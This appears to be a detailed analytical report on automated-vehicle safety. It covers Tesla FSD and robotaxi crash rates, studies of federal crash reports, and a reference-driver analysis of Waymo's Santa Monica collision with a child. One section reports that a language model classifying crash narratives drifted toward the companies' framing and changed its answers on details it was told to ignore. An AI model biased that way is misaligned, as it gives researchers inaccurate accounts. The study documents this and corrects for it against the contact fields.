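Tesla now gives separate US averages for highways and other roads, but the federal data are not divided that way. Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars, assuming that the ratio of highway to non-highway crash rates is the same for all drivers. Nobody has measured how often Americans crash on the roads that Tesla calls highways.

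The two sets of figures are also hard to compare. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman looked at Teslas built before the company added active safety features. These cars are about as old as the average American car, but off the highway they went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the US average. Since age can't explain that gap, he suggests that Tesla's owners may be better drivers or may drive in safer places, or that Tesla may be missing crashes.

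### Supervised Full Self-Driving, road by road

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, is the more capable successor to Autopilot and also handles city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot. In February 2026, Tesla reported one major collision every 5.3 million miles on FSD, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The figure was 2.18 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and 660,000 miles for the US average. So FSD went eight times as far per major collision as the US average, but only 2.4 times as far as the manually driven Teslas.

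The best source for a comparison by type of road is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe. It covers January to October 2025 in North America, and Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The table gives major collisions per million miles. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within a town.

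| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

FSD does better than manual driving on every type of road, so Simpson's paradox does not explain its lead, but easier roads explain some of it. On FSD's mix of roads, manual drivers would have had 0.39 major collisions per million miles, which makes FSD's reduction 49% instead of 61%. FSD's lead is a factor of eight over the country as a whole, but a factor of two over manually driven Teslas on the same types of road.

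The remaining factor of two could come partly from easier driving. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers choose when to turn FSD on. Suppose drivers switch it off for the hardest tenth of their miles on each type of road, and half of all manual crashes happen on such miles. Manual driving on the other nine tenths would then have a crash rate 44% below the manual average, which is nearly the reduction Tesla found. Nobody knows whether drivers are that selective. But Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for people too, and NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility.

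The way Tesla attributes crashes may also favour FSD. It counts a collision against the system if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says this allows for drivers who take over at the last moment. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer than five seconds to react, and the federal reporting order uses a 30-second window. He also says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the impact had destroyed too much of the car. Tesla hasn't published how many crashes its count misses for either reason.

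Koopman concludes that FSD could turn out to be more dangerous than driving without it, then adds "Or not." That seems too noncommittal given the road-by-road data, where FSD leads by a wide margin in all four rows. But those figures describe FSD together with a driver who can correct it, so a mistake the driver catches counts as safe driving, as it did on the Autopilot trips past the Mountain View barrier.

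The mix of roads can also work against Tesla. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), city streets and other non-highway roads accounted for 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates for each type of road, that change would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software drove exactly as before.

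Early results from Europe are good but rest on few collisions. EVWire (2026) reported that Tesla recorded no collisions in 26 million highway miles on FSD in five countries between April and July 2026. At the rate of manually driven Teslas there, FSD would have had about nine. It had six collisions on other roads.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD, and since January 2026 some have carried no safety monitor. On an earnings call that July, the company's AI chief said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means a major collision, this is weak evidence of safety. Tesla puts the US average at one major collision per 660,000 miles, and at that rate an ordinary driver would have a 56% chance of driving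 380,000 miles without one.

The newsletter Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026, 24 of them with no safety monitor in the car. It puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles, roughly twice the estimated rate of federally reported crashes for Waymo. With 24 crashes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the two fleets drive in different places. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury. If there were no others, the rate of injury crashes would be about 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's in Austin, but one crash is too few to support that comparison.

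Tesla's driverless crash rate per mile probably fell in August and September, although the newsletter describes a surge in crashes. There were 9 crashes in August and 6 in September, up from 3 in each of the previous three months, but the fleet was growing quickly. If Tesla's mileage figure and Motorhead's count the same thing, the cars drove about 1.6 million of their 2 million miles after late July, and had 15 of their 24 crashes in August and September.

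Many of the crashes were very minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph and a pothole hit at 5 mph. Including such crashes makes some comparisons unfair to Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported in February that people were four times safer than the robotaxis by Tesla's own metrics, but even the collisions Tesla calls "minor" involve a sudden change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph), so most bumps at walking pace would count against the robotaxis but not against people. Low-speed crashes can still cause harm. Tesla first reported a 2 mph crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

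According to Motorhead, a remote human operator was driving in at least three of the 24 driverless crashes. These crashes belong in the service's crash rate but not in the software's. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well produces no crash report.

Nobody outside Tesla can yet build a matched baseline for these cars. It would have to reflect the limited zone in Austin, which former employees told Reuters the company had filmed and trained its software on for months before the launch. It would also have to reflect the hours of service. Tesla at first stopped its driverless Cybercabs in Austin at 11 pm, which kept them off the road when human crash rates are highest, but it has since moved to round-the-clock service. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent a letter urging NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage,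 road type and operating conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

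## Federal crash reports: what can be learned about cause from the companies' own accounts

Without mileage data, nobody can calculate a crash rate for most robotaxi companies. But the federal Standing General Order (SGO) requires each company to describe its crashes in a short narrative, and NHTSA publishes most of what the companies send. Researchers have used these narratives and the form's other fields to try to work out which crashes were serious, which vehicle hit which, and who contributed most to each crash. The narratives may be unreliable because the companies wrote them.

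### From 1,692 records to 159 crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Their study, supported by the insurers' institute IIHS, put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. They spent most of their effort deciding which reports to count.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
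| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 159 |

Duplicates were common because companies filed updates and because two companies often reported the same crash, as General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, did. The next step removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge.

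The last and hardest step was deciding which robotaxi crashes to compare with the human ones. The human crashes come from police records, but until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report even crashes that caused only a scratch. So the three authors ignored the cars' costly sensors and the company name on the door, and asked of each crash, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They always counted a crash if an air bag deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene.

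They answered yes, maybe or no, and an answer stood if two of the three agreed. Otherwise, all three discussed the case. They ended with 80 yeses and 79 maybes, and counted both to avoid favoring the companies.

As a check, they looked at whether the companies' reports mentioned police involvement. It appeared in 68% of the yeses, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Teoh and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how many of these crashes reached the police. That is doubtful, because the noes were so numerous. Sixteen percent of 577 noes is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, slightly more than the 159 they counted. (Police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report, so the two totals may be closer than they look.)

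### How much depends on the cut-off

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars drove about 50 million miles with no human driver and, over that distance, had 64 of the 159 crashes. The rate for human drivers is 4.06 per million miles. The table shows how the result would change with a different cutoff.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
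|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is an unfair comparison because it includes every Waymo scrape but only the human crashes reported to police. But anyone who divides the raw federal count by Waymo's mileage will get a similar rate.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) avoided judging which crashes were reportable by counting only those for which the federal data showed a police report. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers over an earlier 7.1 million miles. Two different rules both put Waymo's crash rate well below that of human drivers, which is reassuring.

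The results by city vary much more.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

We can learn almost nothing from Austin's figure, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there. At the human rate, its cars would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and they had two. One crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and three would have put it 55% above. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

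Human drivers and Waymo split their miles differently among the four cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities makes little difference, since it lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and gives a reduction of 67%.

### Two human rates for San Francisco

San Francisco's 35% reduction is much smaller than those in Phoenix and Los Angeles, mainly because of the human crash rate used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used 2.40 crashed vehicles per million miles, while Kusano and colleagues used 5.86, from Scanlon and colleagues' benchmarks. Both rates count police-reported crashes on surface streets and don't include an estimate for crashes not reported to police.

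The biggest difference between the two figures is the area they cover. The 5.86 is for San Francisco County, which is the same as the city. People drove 862 million miles on surface streets there in 2022. The 2.40 is for the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, where people drove 8.2 billion miles, so the city accounts for about a tenth of the total.

We can check whether that is enough to explain the gap. At 5.86 per million miles, the city had about 5,050 crashed vehicles in 2022. Teoh and colleagues counted 20,939 in the whole area that year. Subtracting the city leaves about 15,900 crashed vehicles in 7.4 billion miles elsewhere, or 2.2 per million. A dense city at 5.86 and surroundings at 2.2 together give the area's 2022 rate of 2.55. This is rough because the studies differ in which vehicles they count and how they identify freeways. But the IIHS method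 doesn't seem to produce low human rates in general, since its rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles were higher than those of Waymo's researchers.

The choice of years matters much less. The area's rate was 2.55 in 2022, 2.72 in 2023 and 2.03 in 2024. The drop in 2024 came mostly from the official mileage estimate, which rose by more than a quarter that year. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. If the miles had stayed at their 2023 level, the three-year rate would be 2.63 instead of 2.40.

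California's incomplete records of crashes without injuries probably make both rates too low. In the IIHS data, 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The missing records can't explain why the city's rate is so much higher than the area's, and they seem to make the difference look smaller than it is. In 2022, the city had 2.3 times the area's rate of police-reported crashes, but 2.9 times its rate of injury crashes, which police record more reliably.

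The conclusion for San Francisco depends heavily on the baseline. At a human rate of 2.40, Waymo's cars would have had 38 crashes. They had 25, about a third fewer, but with chance variation the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%, so the evidence that they crash less often than human drivers is weak. At a rate of 5.86, they would have had 94 crashes, and the reduction is 73%. The choice matters less for the four cities combined, where it changes the reduction from 67% to 74%.

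The city's rate is the better baseline because Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County during the study. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the wider area is still a reasonable comparison and much easier to define. Their argument seems fair as far as convenience goes, but using the wider area to judge the software gives Waymo too little credit for driving in a place where people crash unusually often.

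### The primary contributor

Rates don't show who was responsible, so the three authors also judged whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash. Of the 159 crashes, they answered yes for 14 and maybe for 9, a total of 23, or 14%. Those 23 include 10 of Waymo's 89 crashes and 10 of Cruise's 50.

All ten of Waymo's crashes of this kind happened in driverless operation, rather than among its 25 crashes with a human supervisor. This may be because supervisors stepped in before the software's mistakes caused crashes. The numbers are small, but if the ten had fallen at random among Waymo's 89 crashes, the chance of all ten being driverless would have been only about 3%.

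The automated vehicle was judged the primary contributor in 7 of the 12 single-vehicle crashes, where there was no other vehicle to blame, but in only 16 of the other 147 crashes.

The software may also have contributed to some of the remaining 136 crashes, because each crash is assigned only one primary contributor. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi brakes later than it should, the other driver is labeled the primary contributor, even though better braking might have prevented the crash. Teoh and colleagues give no detailed rule for choosing the primary contributor, and they did not code whether the site contributed. In the invented case of the left turn behind a hedge, their method might assign the crash to the robotaxi or the oncoming driver, but it could not assign it to the hedge.

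### Striking and struck vehicles

*Quasi-induced exposure* is a way to compare drivers without knowing their mileage. In a two-vehicle rear-end crash, the struck driver often just happened to be in the way, so the number of times a group of vehicles is struck roughly measures how much it drives in traffic. Dividing the number of times the group strikes another vehicle by the number of times it is struck shows how often it causes rear-end crashes relative to its exposure.

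Suppose a fleet makes up 1% of the traffic in a city with 1,000 rear-end crashes. If its cars drive like everyone else's, they should strike another vehicle about 10 times and be struck about 10 times, a ratio of 1. If they strike another vehicle only once but are struck 10 times, the ratio is 0.1. For all vehicles together, the ratio has to be 1, because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

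Jang applied this to the federal reports in a study of how the mix of crash types differs between automated and human-driven vehicles. The human-driven crashes came from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. The automated-vehicle crashes came from 828 SGO incidents in 2021–2024, narrowed to driverless operation. To make the two sets comparable, Jang used several definitions of a reportable crash. Some required an injury, an air bag deployment or a tow, and others used a reasonable-person test like the IIHS one. Jang accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

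Automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers was 1.000. Without Waymo, the ratio for automated vehicles was similar, at 0.143, but there were so few crashes that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of crashes among automated vehicles than among human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definition. This fits the IIHS finding that Waymo had 85% fewer of them per mile. The difference may be more important than it looks, because Scanlon and colleagues found that single-vehicle crashes make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of all police-reported crashes.

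The other type was *turn-across-path* crashes, in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as the invented robotaxi did. Their share of crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers. This finding is less certain because it relies on a language model to sort the crashes from their narratives. Jang also calculated an upper limit without the model by counting every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn as turn-across-path. The ratio then stayed below 1 in most versions of the analysis, but rose to 1.24 or more when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

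Left turns can make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes even if the fleet's left-turn crash rate is no lower. This would happen if the fleet had as many left-turn crashes per mile as human drivers but was hit from behind three times as often. Waymo's total crash rate is also lower, so its left-turn rate is probably very low. We can't tell whether the other companies' left-turn rates are lower than human drivers'.

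### Does abrupt braking invite rear-end crashes?

Relying on the striking-to-struck ratio means assuming that being hit from behind depends mostly on exposure. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly for no good reason will also get hit more often, and each of those crashes would lower its ratio and make it look better.

Jang responds that automated vehicles were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind (52% of these crashes, compared with 65%). This doesn't really answer the objection, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the one behind hits it. Abrupt braking could therefore lower the stationary share.

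Crash rates per mile give a better answer, at least for Waymo. If its cars' braking were leading to many crashes, other drivers would hit them from behind more often per mile than they hit each other. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 0.26 such collisions per million miles for Waymo and 0.43 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 40% lower, though the difference was just within what chance could explain. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. These rates rest on 2 crashes in which a Waymo car struck the vehicle ahead and 13 in which one was struck from behind, a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's.

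Braking alone could lower the ratio from 1 to 0.121 only if it made the cars get hit about eight times as often as normal. Waymo's figures rule that out, but nobody can run the same test on companies that don't publish their mileage.

Some crashes probably did result from bad braking. Teoh and colleagues judged 53 front-to-rear crashes possibly reportable. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3 of these, but they thought it was the likely primary contributor in 7, counting maybes. So in at least four crashes they suspected the automated vehicle even though it was not the striking vehicle.

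### Tows, empty cars and missing text

Several fields in the federal data are easy to misread. A robotaxi company, for example, may tow a lightly damaged car because it can no longer drive itself, so towing is a less reliable sign of serious damage than usual. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Since the automated vehicle was usually the one hit, often while stationary, damage can't explain such a large difference.

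This can create false findings. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

The operator-type field is also easy to misread. Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" to find driverless crashes in 2021–2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and might publish a result about Waymo as one about driverless cars in general.

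Empty cars also lower the injury figures here. In 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three of the fields most useful for finding the cause of a crash: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. NHTSA also removes personal information and gives the month of a crash but not the day. If the redactions hide the street as well, an outsider can't look up the site's crash record or find the matching police report.

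Even a complete narrative can leave out important facts. Among 112 crashes in which the form recorded an air bag deployment, Jang found at least 20 narratives that never mentioned it. The language model classified those 20 crashes as too minor to report.

### A model that followed the companies' wording

Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to read the narratives. One of its tasks was to determine whether the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle or been struck. Jang instructed it to go by which parts of the vehicles touched and to ignore fault.

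The federal form has separate fields for where each vehicle was hit, so Jang could check the model's answers against them. According to those fields, the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. The automated vehicle appeared to be the striking one in 10.7% of crashes based on the fields and 4.1% based on the model's answers. Jang's explanation is that the model drifted towards the companies' framing. The ratio of 0.121 therefore uses the contact fields instead of the model's answers.

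The model was also sensitive to details it had been instructed to disregard. When Jang edited such details in the narratives, for example by changing the company's name or adding that the automated vehicle had been towed, the model changed its answer about reportability in 18% of tests.

The three IIHS researchers read the same kind of text and may have been swayed by it too, though probably not by much when judging which vehicle struck the other. They identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in 14% of their 159 crashes, which is closer to the result from Jang's contact fields than to the model's answers, although the samples differ. The text could more easily have influenced their judgment of who contributed most. A company can mention that the other driver was speeding and leave out that its own car hesitated, and no field on the form would reveal the omission. The figure of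 23 could therefore be too low, and checking it would require video or vehicle data. Lin and colleagues note that the company usually holds the fullest record of what happened but also has a stake in the result.

### Reading the serious crashes one by one

A reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI read 78 reports of Waymo's most serious driverless crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 for *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Each crash involved an injury or an air bag deployment.

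| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

In half of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Better software probably could not have prevented those. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes from the preceding six months. It found driving mistakes in 41 of them and attributed 37 of those mostly or entirely to other drivers. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault involved a front wheel coming off rather than a driving mistake.

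The newer review also found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. Counting which vehicle struck the other would miss this pattern. One Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another driver hit it from behind. A second was hit while standing in a no-stopping zone. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith told the newsletter that one could ask whether stopping there was lawful, but also "would a taxi stop here?" The same stop could meet one of these standards and fail the other.

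In the most instructive case, on a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto Highway 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, a Honda tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

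The Waymo neither struck another vehicle nor was struck, so quasi-induced exposure would leave the crash out. A coder who had to name one primary contributor might well choose the Honda's driver, yet the crash would not have happened if the Waymo had stayed off the freeway. The lack of a shoulder probably mattered too, since the car had nowhere safe to stop. The site, the Honda's driver and Waymo's routing all seem to have contributed, and the routing error also put the car outside its operational design domain. We can identify these factors only because Waymo described the events in some detail. Tesla redacts its narratives, so nobody could do this for a similar crash involving one of its robotaxis.

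### The change in reporting rules in June 2025

Comparisons of older and newer reports have to allow for a change in the reporting rules. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, exempts companies from reporting a minor crash of a driverless car if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less. The exemption does not apply if the car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. Companies must still report every crash that falls under the five-day deadline.

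NHTSA said it wanted to filter out the many incidents in which somebody bumps into a stationary automated vehicle, because they rarely help it find defects. It accepts that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but expects to hear about the severe cases anyway. This is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but minor examples of Waymo's typical mistake, stopping in the wrong place, are now less likely to appear in the data.

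The rule change makes automated vehicles appear more likely to be the striking vehicle in a crash. In the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 68 of 736 crashes, or 9%. In half of the 736 crashes, it was stationary and the crash was too minor for a person to report. If the new rule had removed all of those crashes, the striking share would have doubled to 18% with no change in how the cars drove.

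The rule should save researchers some reading, but perhaps not enough. NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year. Teoh and colleagues had only 977 incidents from three and a half years, and they call their method unsustainable. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to use the same injury and crash-type codes as the police. A language model could read the narratives much faster, but someone would have to check its answers against the contact fields, as Jang did.

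## Santa Monica, January 2026: would a careful human driver have hit the child?

A crash report may not show whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. One way to find out is to model a *reference driver*, an attentive and competent human, in the same situation and calculate the outcome. Waymo publicly made this comparison after one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The company said its car hit her at under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

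This is plausible as a claim about braking, but it assumes that the human would have been driving as fast as the Waymo when the girl ran out. A slightly slower driver might not have hit her at all.

### The school run on 24th Street

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released in March. At about 8:30 on a clear, dry Friday morning, the Waymo dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. It then turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the intersection it had just left.

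The girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved toward the front of that vehicle and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

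Some early accounts differed from the safety board's. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's own investigation, describes a double-parked SUV, several other double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. The safety board, which had video from the school's surveillance camera and from the car, describes the Suburban as part of the queue. Police said the girl crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

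The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was well within it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The board has not said how fast the Waymo was going inside that zone.

Waymo's crash report to the government contains much less detail. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the public record, gives the car's speed only as 6 mph. An analyst relying on the federal database would not learn that the car had approached at 17 mph or that a 15 mph zone had just ended.

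The board had not named a probable cause by September 2026, and NHTSA has published no outcome. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

### How a reference driver works

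The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the moment at which the driver could first see the hazard.
2. Add a response time, during which the car continues at its original speed.
3. Apply the brakes.
4. Calculate how fast the car is going when it reaches the point of impact.

If the brakes act at full strength at once, the last step is a single equation:

**impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt)**

Here *v* is the car's speed when the hazard appears, *d* is its distance from the point of impact, *t* is the response time and *a* is the deceleration. The term *d* − *vt* is the distance left for braking. If it is zero or less, the car hits at its original speed. If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time.

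Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) describes this driver as always attentive and never distracted or tired. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no real person drives like that all the time.

The hardest step is starting the clock. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the subject presses a pedal, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such clear signal. Waymo's researchers therefore start the clock when the driver first gets surprising evidence of a conflict, such as a child's head appearing beyond a bumper. They then measure the *ramp-up time*, which runs from that moment until the evidence is complete. The response time is a straight-line function of the ramp-up time:

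**response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time**

Drivers respond faster when the ramp-up is short, as when a child runs out from behind an SUV, than when it is long, as when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo used records of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began to fit the line relating ramp-up to response time.

Lowering the intercept makes the reference driver react faster, which sets a stricter standard. Kusano and colleagues say Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles because the injuries are likely to be worse.

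NIEON's braking is less abrupt than in the equation. It builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. NIEON can also swerve. In Waymo's tests, the researchers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. This makes the simulated driver look better than a real one, who would have to choose without knowing how each option would turn out.

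### Is 14 mph plausible?

Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which made the claim, gives three speeds: the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact, and the human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It gives no distances or response times, but if we assume that both drivers start at 17 mph from the same spot and brake equally hard, we can work out how much sooner the Waymo must have braked.

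At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human therefore starts to brake 2.3 metres later, which at 17 mph is 0.3 seconds. For decelerations from 5 to 9 metres per second squared, the gap is between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

Waymo is in effect claiming that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an alert human would have. That is easy to believe of a computer with sensors all round the car.

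The figure even seems generous to the human. One influential list of driver response times gives 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one, and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly intrudes into the road. Later researchers object to any fixed list because response times depend so much on the situation. If the human in Waymo's comparison took 0.75 seconds, the Waymo took about 0.45, and a human who needed 1.25 seconds would have hit the girl at 17 mph before braking.

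Some of the 0.3-second gap may come from how quickly the brakes reach full force rather than from alertness. If the human takes half a second to reach full braking and the car brakes fully at once, that difference accounts for most of the gap. Real cars also take some time to reach full braking, so the true effect is probably smaller.

The 14 mph figure depends heavily on the assumed response time, though. A response time of 0.75 seconds would put the girl about 7 metres ahead when she comes into view. From that distance, a human who responded a tenth of a second sooner would hit her at 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth later would hit her at 16 mph. A small change in the strictness setting, or in the video frame at which the clock starts, would make that much difference.

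A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, which matters a good deal to a child it hits. If the question is only who would have braked better from 17 mph, Waymo is probably right.

### The speed at which the conflict begins

The table keeps the same assumptions (7 metres of warning and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared) and changes only each driver's speed when the girl appears.

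| Speed when she appears | Impact speed, attentive human (0.75 s) | Impact speed, Waymo (0.45 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 22 mph |
| 20 mph | 19 mph | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | 6 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive human driving at 14 mph does as well as the Waymo at 17 mph, and one driving at 13 mph doesn't hit the child. In this conflict, driving 3 mph slower helps about as much as reacting 0.3 seconds faster.

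The Waymo would also have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. This result does not depend on the response time or the deceleration in the table, because braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 253, from 289 to 36. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the child.

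These calculations assume that every car is the same distance from the girl when she appears and that the point of impact is fixed. But she was crossing from the Waymo's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she was almost out of its path. A car that reached her path a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping, which is another advantage of driving slowly.

Would a careful driver have been doing 13 mph? Koopman, a safety specialist who called Waymo's life-saving claims "hype", argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that drivers should expect a child to appear between vehicles at drop-off time. He objects that Waymo's comparison starts when the child becomes visible and ignores whether the car should already have been more cautious. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of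 the school run or taken another route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Koopman makes the same point about a collision six days earlier, when a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit the opening door of a parked car. Zoox said the collision was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have seen that somebody was likely to get out, and slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

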